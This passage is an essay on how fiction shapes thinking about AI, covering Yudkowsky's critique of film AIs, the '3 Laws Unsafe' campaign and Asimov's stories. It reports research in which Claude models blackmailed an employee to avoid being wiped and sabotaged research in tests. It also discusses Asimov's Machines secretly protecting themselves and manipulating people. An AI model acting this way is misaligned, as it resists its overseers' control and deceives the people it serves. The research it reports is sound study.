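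Yudkowsky's separate list of films includes accurate and inaccurate examples. He called *The Matrix* an excellent film with unrealistic AIs. He was interested in about 20 minutes of *Terminator 2* that are missing from the cinema version. In the cinema version, the machine that protects the boy John Connor picks up human behaviour just by being around people. In the missing scenes, Connor takes out the machine's neural-network chip, flips a switch that lets it learn, and tells it to behave more like a human. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film but the uncut one explained events much better, because the machine changes itself on instruction and does not simply become human.

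In the same list, he wrote that the enemy machines in the *Terminator* films have too little personality to be Evil Hollywood AIs. But elsewhere in the book he uses Skynet, the enemy computer in *Terminator 2*, as one of his two standard examples of the type. If the list is right, Skynet is a poor example of the human-like villain he was complaining about.

### The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

Three years later the Singularity Institute used the film *I, Robot* to bring these arguments to a wider public. Twentieth Century Fox released the film, named after Asimov's 1950 story collection, on 16 July 2004. That May, the Institute had asked for volunteers to help with a website about the Laws. In its appeal, preserved in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the Institute described the Laws as a popular view of how to construct a moral AI and said it wanted readers to think critically and technically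 about whether they would work. Asimov had often explored the Laws' failures himself, so the Institute hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

Tyler Emerson (2004), the Institute's executive director, announced the site in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* the day before the film opened. He welcomed the film as a chance to interest more people in AI research, but called the constraints it portrayed extremely dangerous. The plans included essays, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. Emerson also sent a notice to the popular blog Boing Boing (2004) and to the technology site Slashdot, where it appeared in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* above a reader's review of the film. In the notice, he promised to explore the "non-fictional problems" of the Laws.

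In the film, a central computer concludes from the Laws that it must take control of people to protect them, and uses robots to do so. The plot matches the Institute's view that the Laws are unsafe, but the film was awkward for the campaign because it presents the danger as a robot uprising, the kind of image Yudkowsky had accused Hollywood of spreading.

Extracts on a Finnish blog, *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (2004), show that the site's contributors used quite different arguments. Sandberg repeated the lesson he had drawn six years earlier, that people should not trust simplicity unconditionally. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's advocacy director, argued that human goals derive from the ones evolution gave us, and that even someone who decided to throw those out would base the decision on them.

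Anissimov's argument, applied to an AI that rewrites itself, suggests that the AI's first goals will influence every later version, so designers should concentrate on getting those right. But later goals could derive from good first goals and still end up far from them. Something similar happened in human evolution, which favoured traits that led to more children, though many people with those traits choose to have none.

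Greg Bear, whose novel Yudkowsky had recommended, contributed an essay on the stories themselves, *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*. Bear wrote that the robots' failures usually come from contradictions within the Laws, while the robots remain innocent, "like perpetual children". He thought their problems were the moral problems of any thinking person, and he ended by asking whether the Ten Commandments were only a longer version of the Three Laws.

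This is a good reading of Asimov, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's position in two ways. If the robots are innocent, the Laws are not holding back an unfriendly will. And Yudkowsky had told readers to stop treating robots as people in disguise.

The Institute's claim to continue Asimov's own criticism is only partly right. Asimov wrote many stories in which the Laws cause trouble, but Gizmodo quotes a 1981 article in which he said that people would actually use the Laws to govern robots, and that they were the only way for rational humans to deal with robots "or with anything else". *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a page from the University of Memphis, suggests that the stories fit with this confidence because they show the Laws failing only in extreme circumstances, which leaves readers thinking that the Laws are nearly perfect. The Institute borrowed Asimov's habit of testing the Laws until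 they failed, but drew a conclusion that he rejected.

Some people doubted that the Laws were worth attacking. The day after the film opened, a member of an online physics forum directed readers to the campaign in a thread titled *Are Asimov's three laws of robotics safe?* (2004). Another member objected that the Laws were fictional, devices for setting up problem stories, and so only had to sound plausible. The campaign's supporter agreed that few real AI projects planned to use them, but answered that the same arguments count against any approach based on unchangeable moral rules. He also referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*.

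The Laws did have some practical influence. According to Hedlund and Persson, they inspired the European Union and the South Korean government, which drew up a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007.

### Two contemporaries

Bill Hibbard also rejected the Laws, though Yudkowsky had criticised his proposal to train an AI on smiles. In a slide called *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, Hibbard noted that laws are always ambiguous and require judges, and that nobody wants a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His warning applies even if the AI isn't hostile, since a strong optimiser could use a loophole because it was the nearest unblocked strategy. Hibbard's own designs relied on learning. By 2004 he was proposing a design with two layers. People's expressions of agreement would teach the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then reinforce its actions.

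Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then chief technology officer of Webmind, had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. He later told Gizmodo that he too thought the Laws would fail, because the meaning of their ambiguous terms depends on the mind that interprets them. But he suggested that a machine with a flexible sense of ethics could use rules as a rough guide, much as people use moral rules to adjust instincts they already have.

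Gizmodo also interviewed Louie Helm, then deputy director of MIRI, who found nothing inspiring in the Laws. Helm called them "inherently adversarial", a complaint Yudkowsky had made earlier, and wanted researchers to turn the philosophical questions into precise mathematics before anyone tried to engineer a solution. Goertzel expected good theories of machine ethics to come only after people had built early general AIs and experimented on them. He conceded that this might alarm anyone who had watched *Terminator* too many times.

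### Using stories without believing them

Writers can, without contradiction, reject stories as evidence and still use them for publicity and teaching. Emerson needed *I, Robot* to draw a crowd, which it would have done whether or not its plot was realistic. The uncut *Terminator 2* helped Yudkowsky explain a machine that changes on instruction, but he did not base his account of such machines on the film. He was already wary of fictional evidence in 2001, when he remarked that no author of a tale about wishes had ever met a real djinn. He wrote his essay on the fallacy of treating fiction as evidence in 2007.

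People who discussed the Laws did not always separate illustration from evidence. When the Institute's appeal for volunteers reached a mailing list in May 2004, Adrian Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, began with an argument that does not rely on fiction. The Laws are in English, and because the meanings of English words shift, a programmer who translated them into code could capture only what they meant at the time. He then supported his case with plots in which Asimov's robots get around the Laws or end up in an endless loop. Like the stories Clarke used, these plots are counterexamples and cannot show how a real machine would behave.

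The same problem affects the criticisms in Gizmodo. Helm lists the Laws' failure even in fiction among their faults. Goertzel said that the Laws fail in the stories because failure is interesting, and then credited them with teaching us that any attempt to reduce ethics to specific rules is bound to fall apart. If Asimov had written only stories in which the Laws worked perfectly, neither critic would have accepted the stories as evidence that the Laws were safe. Stories in which the Laws fail deserve no more weight. Similarly, having seen *Terminator* doesn't make people's worry about building AI first and developing the theory later any weaker.

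Yudkowsky believed that films shape what people expect of AI even though everyone knows the plots are invented. If he was right, the novels he recommended do the same, and a reader who grows fond of Dorfl may come to think a friendly machine is easier to build than it is.

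## Is it a fallacy to reason from fiction?

Twelve years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2002) gave a reason in *Existential Risks* to distrust our sense of which futures are realistic. He noted that much of what people see and read about the future is fiction. If films and novels shape what seems plausible to us, we will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He called this good-story bias. His example was humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor. This may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch, so people seldom see films about it.

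Bostrom suggested that anyone who suspects this bias may want to raise the probability of boring scenarios and lower that of dramatic ones. He thought this might even increase the estimated total risk of catastrophe, since people had been ignoring the dull ways it could happen. However, he supposed that fiction has this effect and did not measure it, so his paper doesn't show how large the correction should be. The correction also applies to his own later work. A world of people with paralysed smiles is at least as memorable as a robot army, so a consistent reader should lower the probability of that particular ending too, though this doesn't affect the general argument about badly specified goals.

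Yudkowsky made a broader complaint, which he set out in full in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). LessWrong's glossary traces his phrase for it to a talk he gave in 2003. He reported that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a mention of the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some people defended the habit, arguing that nobody was claiming the films were true and that science fiction writers had already done a lot of useful thinking about the future. Yudkowsky gave several reasons against it, some much stronger than others.

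### Why a plot is a poor forecast

Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's extinction example and agreed that fiction misrepresents the future in specific ways. He added that correcting for these distortions isn't enough, because a novelist has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrated this with a mock adventure story in which there is a significant chance that the hero is somebody else, and the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

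Each detail a novelist adds makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a plot has twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. People easily overlook this because they refer to them all by a short name, such as "the *Terminator* scenario".

The same is true of the stories that alignment researchers write. Arbital's story about heroin follows a single path, and nobody should expect those events to happen in that order. The story is useful because of the general argument that comes with it. Yudkowsky is right that a plot is not a forecast, but a forecaster could still use plots, for instance by writing twenty of them to explore a range of outcomes.

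### Remembering what never happened

Yudkowsky thought that some people make the mistake of treating *The Terminator* as if it were a past case from some other planet. Asked to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They might use the same tone to ask about the fall of an Italian city-state. Hardly anyone takes the film for a prophecy, and Yudkowsky pointed out that its viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the films' nuclear war begins.

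His explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People also generalise quickly from a few examples, so after seeing three zebras they expect the next one to be much the same. In the same way, someone who has seen three Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, may expect anyone with a computer link in their brain to be cold, even though the Borg are fictional.

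In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky described the opposite error, that real disasters move us too little because we only read about them. His 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases and global risks gives the example of people who have lived through minor floods and treat them as the upper limit of what a flood can do. Once protected against minor floods, they build on the flood plain, and a major flood then does so much damage that the yearly average rises. He suggested that people may also underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

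These errors can combine. With no real AI catastrophe to remember, people may assume that none will happen. If they try to imagine one, they will probably think of a film. They may then dismiss the subject because they can only picture armed robots marching through ruins.

Yudkowsky's evidence that this happens with AI came from his own conversations and general findings about memory. A film can change beliefs. According to *Cracks in the glass*, an essay on fiction and moral learning, Oliver Stone's *JFK* strongly influenced even well-educated viewers. But *JFK* is about a real event, and an effect on beliefs about the past may not carry over to beliefs about future machines.

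### Starting from the wrong question

Yudkowsky also objected that people take their questions about the future from films. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. He compared this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if it had no other options. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than how many kinds of mind could be built or how much depends on the way the first one starts out.

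He made a related point with numbers. A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. Yudkowsky called the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". In other words, it is one very specific possibility among so many that it starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Its odds then improve as evidence comes in:

| Bits of evidence | Odds for the claim | Probability |
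|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 107 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |

Raising the claim from odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ to one chance in five takes 98 bits of evidence, and making it nearly certain takes only 9 more. Over nine-tenths of the evidence is therefore needed just to single out the claim as worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skips that step. If they treat the question as an even bet and then find 7 bits of real evidence, they will put the odds at 128 to 1 in favour, when the correct odds are still 1 to 2⁹³, or roughly 1 to 10²⁸.

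The arithmetic is sound, but the figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on how specific the claim is. The claim that machines will keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world needs far more evidence than the claim that a powerful AI will do something its makers would have refused, which covers a vast range of futures. If the broader claim started at odds of 1 to 1,000, it would need only about 10 bits to reach an even chance. The calculation is therefore a strong objection to defending the plot of a film, but a much weaker one to taking only a general worry from it. Someone who first meets a claim at the cinema can also reason soundly about it by gathering the missing evidence afterwards, though Yudkowsky doubted that many people do.

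Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that they stop people from using their own imagination: "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you". This probably depends on the story. "With Folded Hands" leads readers to ask what its robots were ordered to do, which is a better question than whether humans or robots would win. Any opening example, including a philosopher's, steers the discussion that follows. Bostrom's example of the smiling faces directs attention to a single machine with a badly chosen goal and away from, say, a dozen machines with different owners. This is a reason to start from several different examples, but not to exclude fiction in particular.

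### Bad logic or a bad sample?

Reasoning from fiction is a mistake about evidence, so "logical fallacy" is not quite the right name for it. A logical fallacy is a fault in the form of an argument, and "Skynet started a war, so a real AI might start one" has the same form as "That bridge collapsed in a high wind, so this one might". Arguing from one case is weak, but engineers often do it reasonably. The Skynet argument fails because Skynet's war never happened. Yudkowsky's own explanation in *Making History Available* is that fiction is "not drawn from the same distribution" as the real universe, which is an objection to the sample rather than to the argument's form.

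The LessWrong glossary defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Selection and invention are separate faults. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore safe landings, so readers who go by the headlines will overestimate the danger. But the crashes did happen, and a statistician who knows the total number of flights can work out the true rate. Crashes in films are invented, so even complete knowledge of how studios choose their scripts would not reveal the crash rate. One can at least try to correct for good-story bias, which is a problem of selection, but no such correction exists for the invention that fictional evidence also involves.

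The definition is too broad, though, because some statements in novels are reliable. In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) discuss readers who learn from Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* that Anne Boleyn was tried and executed for treason. Their belief is reasonable, because historical novelists normally follow the historical record on main events. Readers who conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character are less justified, since Mantel claims the right to speculate about motives. A story about future robots has no historical record to follow, so readers don't have this reason to trust its main events.

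A commenter on the LessWrong post *Learning from counterfactuals* saw no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as people do not mix up what each is about. That is true, but it gives little support for using fiction as evidence about real AI. *Colossus* is strong evidence of its own plot and weaker evidence of what its author thought about computers.

### How much is an author's choice worth?

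Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. In a discussion about the intelligence explosion, someone said that Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect links between brains and computers to make people much more intelligent. Their evidence was Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that Blumenthal doesn't exist, so he can't be crippled. Yudkowsky could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict the character this way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to Vinge's best forecast. He thought that putting it this way would give Vinge's choice its appropriate weight as evidence, but he did not say how much weight that was.

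A rough calculation suggests that Vinge's novel provides very little evidence about whether such links do much for intelligence. Suppose Vinge has a 60% chance of being right about this, a 60% chance of writing a character who matches his opinion, and a 40% chance of writing the opposite because the plot needs it. If the links do little, the chance that his novel contains a weak character is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If they do a lot, it is 48%. Reading the novel should therefore raise an undecided reader's confidence that the links do little from 50% to 52%, which is about a ninth of a bit of evidence.

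A novel by a better author is only slightly stronger evidence. If Vinge is right 80% of the time and matches his characters to his opinions 90% of the time, the two chances become 74% and 26%, and the novel provides about one and a half bits of evidence. These percentages are all made up, but any such evidence depends on both the author's judgement and the demands of the plot, and each weakens it. Novelists also read one another, so ten novels provide less evidence than ten independent sources would.

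Asking authors what they think is much better than inferring it from their fiction. In his 1993 paper on the singularity, Vinge listed close links between people and computers among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the opinion his reader had inferred from the novel.

### Evidence and insight

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, accepted that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insight. He mainly meant that it can suggest a hypothesis that readers had not thought of but should give a significant probability once they have. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis, but people have limited time to think, so a novelist's idea can save them effort, much as reading a mathematical proof is easier than finding it.

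Dai's example was Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Yudkowsky had also recommended. The novel gave Dai the idea that intelligence may be the ultimate power in the universe, and that a reputation for clear thinking online could be a source of power because it might change the minds of a few people who matter. He said that such ideas had greatly influenced his life.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's calculation. A novel can bring one hypothesis out of a huge number to a reader's attention, but the reader still needs evidence to justify singling it out. One commenter on Dai's post argued that the novel also supplies a little of that evidence, because somebody probably did some thinking to arrive at the hypothesis, which makes it more likely to be true than a randomly generated one. That must be right, but the same is true of most hypotheses.

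Dai's comparison with a proof is too generous. A reader can check each step of a proof, but can't find out whether intelligence is the ultimate power by rereading Vinge. In a novel where the cleverest beings always win, the idea will feel convincing whether or not it is true. In *What Insight Literature?*, a writer on the blog Overcoming Bias asked what evidence shows that readers of such stories gain insight rather than merely feel that they have.

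Two commenters on Dai's post had found fiction useful but also saw problems with it. One had learned from the T-1000, the robot assassin in *Terminator 2*, to imagine an agent that just pursues its goal efficiently, and thought this might have helped them later to understand optimisation without human motives. They also noticed that the plot makes no sense for such an agent, because a real T-1000 would have killed John Connor as soon as it had a clear view of him, and Skynet could have sent a 100-megaton bomb instead. The other commenter had found *1984* amazingly useful, but later decided that it had made them paranoid.

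A third commenter thought that serious people should not look for ideas in stories at all. They should ask directly what could happen, not what setting would suit an entertaining plot. The commenter saw this as the difference between *Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Direct analysis is clearly better where somebody has done it. But Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom raised the idea of an intelligence explosion outside science fiction, so anyone who refused to take ideas from stories might well have missed it.

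### Stories as thought experiments

Scientists and philosophers also reason about events that never took place. Schrödinger's cat, like Skynet, is imaginary. If thought experiments can teach us something, perhaps novels can too.

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks fiction can help us understand the real world. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) describes thought experiments as scientific fictions and literary fictions as aesthetic thought experiments. She explains both through exemplification, in which a thing draws attention to some of its own features. A tailor's swatch, for example, exemplifies the colour and weave of a cloth but not its size. Because exemplification is selective, Elgin argues, a model that is strictly false can still help us understand the thing it represents. A physicist can learn about real slopes by imagining one without friction. Similarly, a robot story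 might exemplify one feature of an order, such as its lack of any limit, even if everything else in the story is fantasy.

It is hard to know which features carry over to the real world. A physicist can polish a real slope and check whether a ball behaves more and more as the theory predicts. Williamson's readers in 1947 had no robots to run a similar check on.

The British philosopher Gregory Currie is sceptical, writing in *Book Symposium* that the comparison between fictions and good thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". In *Imagining and Knowing*, a review of the book in which Currie makes this case, Peter Lamarque gives the reasons as the complexity of literary narratives and the importance of style. Currie and colleagues explain that a thought experiment works best when it concentrates on one precise problem and leaves out subplots and rhetoric. A good novel keeps up its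 surprises and vivid characters for days, so readers struggle to separate their response to the issue from their response to the storytelling. In *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, Borstner and Todorović also reject Elgin's claim, partly because they think the analogy between fictions and experiments fails.

*Cracks in the glass* explains the problem with an analogy to skiing. Someone who wants to ski better could study a slow-motion film of a champion, because it records what the champion did. A slow-motion cartoon may look just as elegant, but it shows only what the animator believes about skiing or thinks would look good. Before copying it, a learner should ask how the animator knew what to draw. The essay's main target is the detailed psychology in novels such as Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*.

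Robot stories are often short and turn on a single rule, so the objection about complexity affects them less than James. They are still cartoons in the relevant sense, because the author decides how the robot behaves. This does little harm when the behaviour follows from a rule the reader can see, since they can check the reasoning, but it matters far more when the plot depends on how such a machine would learn or think.

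In *Learning from Fiction?*, Brian Boyd objects to Currie's whole approach, arguing that Currie underrates imagination because science advances through bold ideas that often overturn what seemed secure. Boyd describes well where scientific ideas come from, but scientists then test those ideas, and Currie complains that nobody tests what readers believe they have learned from novels.

### What one coherent story can refute

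Stories are most useful as counterexamples. "With Folded Hands", for example, is a counterexample to the claim that guardian robots can never do harm. A care robot might be ordered to stop its patient from falling. In one coherent story it straps her to the bed, and in another it fits handrails around the house. The first story refutes the claim that a robot with this order can never harm its patient, even though the robot does no harm in the second.

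Neither story supports a prediction about real care robots. Anyone who cites the straps as evidence that such robots will harm people has to explain why the handrails are not equally good evidence that they won't. A story cannot show that something will happen if someone could write an equally coherent one with the same rules and the opposite ending, as they could for most robot plots.

A story must also meet two conditions before it can refute anything. The first is that its events must be possible. Hazlett, in *Imagination that amounts to knowledge from fiction*, notes that being able to imagine a situation seems to be evidence that it is possible. A commenter on *Making History Available* argued that a very detailed story also rules out the worry that the idea contradicts itself, but thought this effect was weak and that people overestimate it. A contradiction that would be obvious in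 a paragraph can also go unnoticed in a long novel.

The other condition is that the story describes the rules correctly. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, supposedly under the controls then in force. Currie and colleagues use it to defend the use of imagined failures in general, since a planner who waits for a real one will learn too late. But they add that the disaster in the film is widely thought to depend on getting the actual procedures wrong. If so, the film showed a flaw in controls that did not exist. Stories about the Three Laws are easier to check, because the Laws are a short text and a reader can see whether the plot follows them.

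### Stories as training data

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that stories might mislead the public, or even a programmer, but could not directly influence the machines they describe. This was a reasonable assumption in 2007, but language models now learn from human writing that includes science fiction.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how stories affect Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one, Claude has the goal of serving American interests and can read a company's emails. It learns that the company is about to wipe it and that an employee called Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle stopped the wipe.

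The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training was almost entirely ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance for a situation like this. They thought Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. A separate test on sabotaging research fits this explanation. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name.

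To test the idea, Kutasov and colleagues used a model to write clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. The researchers then trained a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these stories, followed by a general set of chat transcripts. For comparison, they trained another copy on the transcripts alone. The version trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

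A larger experiment added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a collection of documents about the constitution. Many of these stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings. Compared with the documents alone, the mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by factors of between 1.3 and 3. With a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though this drop cannot be credited to the stories alone.

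These experiments are good evidence that fiction can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of why. The comparison model in the 14-million-token experiment was given no stories, so the result does not show whether the effect came from stories about a well-behaved AI or from more fiction of any kind. The researchers were unsure what the stories needed to contain, and thought that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Other experiments cut misbehaviour to about zero without stories, by training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas.

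The study also does not show that science fiction caused the original blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues thought that Claude had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they added good stories to the training and did not remove bad ones. Adding good stories could help even if bad ones had not caused the blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company's broader explanation, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Besides fiction, such text could include news reports, forum arguments and essays by alignment researchers warning about hostile machines.

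A story can therefore now be evidence about a real AI, but only in a limited way. The plot of *Colossus* is still invented, but a model trained on many plots like it is somewhat more likely to act like Colossus in a similar scene if its later training offers no better guidance. So testers have a good reason to take scenarios from well-known stories. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such texts the model learned from and what its developers did afterwards, and the evidence doesn't apply to a machine that learns in some other way. It also concerns imitation, which is different from perverse instantiation. A model may copy a fictional villain whatever goal its makers gave it, whereas Bostrom's smile-maximiser would paralyse faces even if it had never read a story.

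## Do Asimov's Three Laws fail for the reasons his stories give?

The Three Laws are a few sentences long, so a reader can check each of Asimov's plots against them. Writers on alignment agree that the Laws would go wrong, as *Creating Friendly AI* and the "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign argued, but they don't always expect the failures Asimov depicted.

### What Asimov wanted from the Laws

According to Clarke, Asimov worked out the Laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, to deal with the possibility that robots would harm people, and then built them into the brains of all his fictional robots. Drawing on Asimov's essays, Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, reports in *The 3 Laws of Robotics* that Asimov saw the Laws as an explicit statement of the safety measures in any human tool. A power saw, for example, has a guard (First Law), cuts when its user switches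 it on (Second Law), and is sturdy enough to survive ordinary use (Third Law).

The comparison with saw guards helps explain how Asimov could say in 1981, after forty years of stories about the Laws failing, that people would really use them. Saw guards sometimes fail too, and nobody concludes that saws are better without them. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that Asimov had probably designed the Laws to fail in interesting ways. Asimov may well have wanted both a good source of plots and a sensible safety rule. But a robot can obey the First Law only if it can tell what a human is and what would harm one, while a saw guard doesn't have to recognise a hand to protect it.

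### "Runaround"

Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the cells that protect their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. The men find him circling the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

Powell works out that each Law sets up a "potential" in a robot's brain. Carbon monoxide near the pool can corrode Speedy's iron body, so the Third Law drives him back more strongly the closer he gets. His makers had strengthened that Law because he was expensive. Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law drives Speedy forward only weakly. At a certain distance the two potentials are equal, and he circles there.

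To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 10, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 14 at the pool, falling by 2 for every mile away from it. The push equals the pull two miles out, so he returns to that distance whenever he moves closer or further away. The engineers try to break the balance by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. If that adds 4 to the push, Speedy retreats to four miles, then drifts back to two as the gas disperses. An order with a strength of 15 would have taken him all the way to the pool.

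Powell finally walks so far into the sunlight that he can't get back by himself, and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the robot returns in 42 minutes.

The Laws as Asimov worded them would not produce this failure. A robot must protect itself only if doing so doesn't conflict with an order, so a robot that followed that wording would have walked into the gas however casually Donovan gave the order. Speedy circles because his brain weighs the Second Law against the Third, and his makers had changed the weights. The story is therefore a counterexample to one way of building the Laws into a robot, not to their ranking.

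Weights alone would not make Speedy circle either. A robot that compared complete plans would either fetch the selenium and accept the damage or stay away and remain intact. Speedy circles because he responds only to the push and pull at the spot where he is standing, so he settles where the two balance. Real robots that navigate by adding up an attraction to their destination and a repulsion from obstacles can get stuck in much the same way. The fault Asimov found is real, but it is specific to this method of control and has little to do with rules about harm.

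### "The Evitable Conflict"

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has noticed small errors. World Steel is producing too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, and output has fallen at a Spanish mercury mine. Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that this won't work, and gives another explanation:

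1. When a manager disobeys a Machine, his disobedience becomes part of its data. The Machine can then adjust its next answer so that he reaches the best result by disobeying it.
2. The Machines work for everybody, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity and not to a single human being.
3. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines would be the likeliest cause of it. The Machines therefore protect themselves first.
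4. They have caused the errors deliberately, to move their opponents out of important jobs.
5. People would be unhappy to learn that they no longer control their future. Since unhappiness is a kind of harm, the Machines won't explain what they are doing.

Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because it means an end to all wars.

The third step anticipates a general argument about AI. A machine can't pursue its goal once it is destroyed, so almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Yudkowsky (2016), in the Stanford University talk *AI Alignment*, used the term "instrumental convergence" for the wider idea that different long-term goals lead to similar short-term strategies. Asimov's Machines protect themselves without resentment or pride, unlike Evil Hollywood AI. They also keep quiet about what they are doing, as Bostrom's machine does about its plan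 to use electrodes.

The second step is the weakest, because nothing in the First Law lets a robot replace "a human being" with "humanity". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* notes that the Machines technically break the First Law, though only by doing very small amounts of harm. Calvin defends this by saying that a Machine may do minimal harm to save a greater number, but the First Law as written does not allow such trade-offs. Decades later Asimov addressed this by adding a "Zeroth Law" about humanity, which ranks above the other three.

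Whether the story shows perverse instantiation depends on whether the Machines' makers would have refused the outcome if they had foreseen it. Byerley would have refused it, but Calvin would not. She admits that she doesn't know where the Machines are leading people. She says the best future might be a farming society, complete urbanisation, a caste system or anarchy, and that only the Machines know which.

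Her whole explanation is a guess based on long experience with robots. A faulty Machine that gave bad advice and refused to explain it would look the same to Byerley. People who had handed their economy to such a system would need a way to tell good judgement from a mistake. Asimov doesn't provide one, and the plot moves past the problem because he gives the last word to a trusted expert.

### Why the First Law would decide everything

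Yudkowsky began his Stanford talk with the Three Laws. In MIRI's transcript of *AI Alignment*, he credits the main technical objection to Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook with Stuart Russell. Norvig observed that the Second and Third Laws don't matter, because there is always a tiny chance that a human could come to harm. The textbook's example is a robot that stops somebody from crossing the street because the chance of harm isn't zero.

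The objection assumes strict priority, a ranking in which any gain on a higher rule, however small, outweighs every gain on a lower one. Suppose an owner orders a robot to fetch coffee. If it goes, it might scald somebody, or be out of the room when its owner chokes. If it stays and stands guard, the risk is slightly lower:

| Action | Chance of harm | Value of obeying the order |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 1.0 in a billion | 1 |
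| Stand guard | 0.9 in a billion | 0 |

Under strict priority, the robot compares the chances of harm first and considers the order only if they tie. Standing guard is safer by one chance in ten billion, so the robot stands guard. Exact ties almost never happen, so the First Law determines practically every decision.

Now suppose the designers use weights, as Speedy's did for the lower two Laws. Let *w* be the number of coffees that avoiding one harm is worth:

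score = value of obeying − *w* × chance of harm

Fetching the coffee scores 1 − *w* × 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, and standing guard scores 0 − *w* × 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Fetching scores higher when *w* is less than 10¹⁰, so the robot fetches the coffee unless harm counts more than ten billion times as much as the coffee. If the coffee is worth a dollar and the designers value avoiding harm at $10 million, the extra risk from fetching costs a tenth of a cent.

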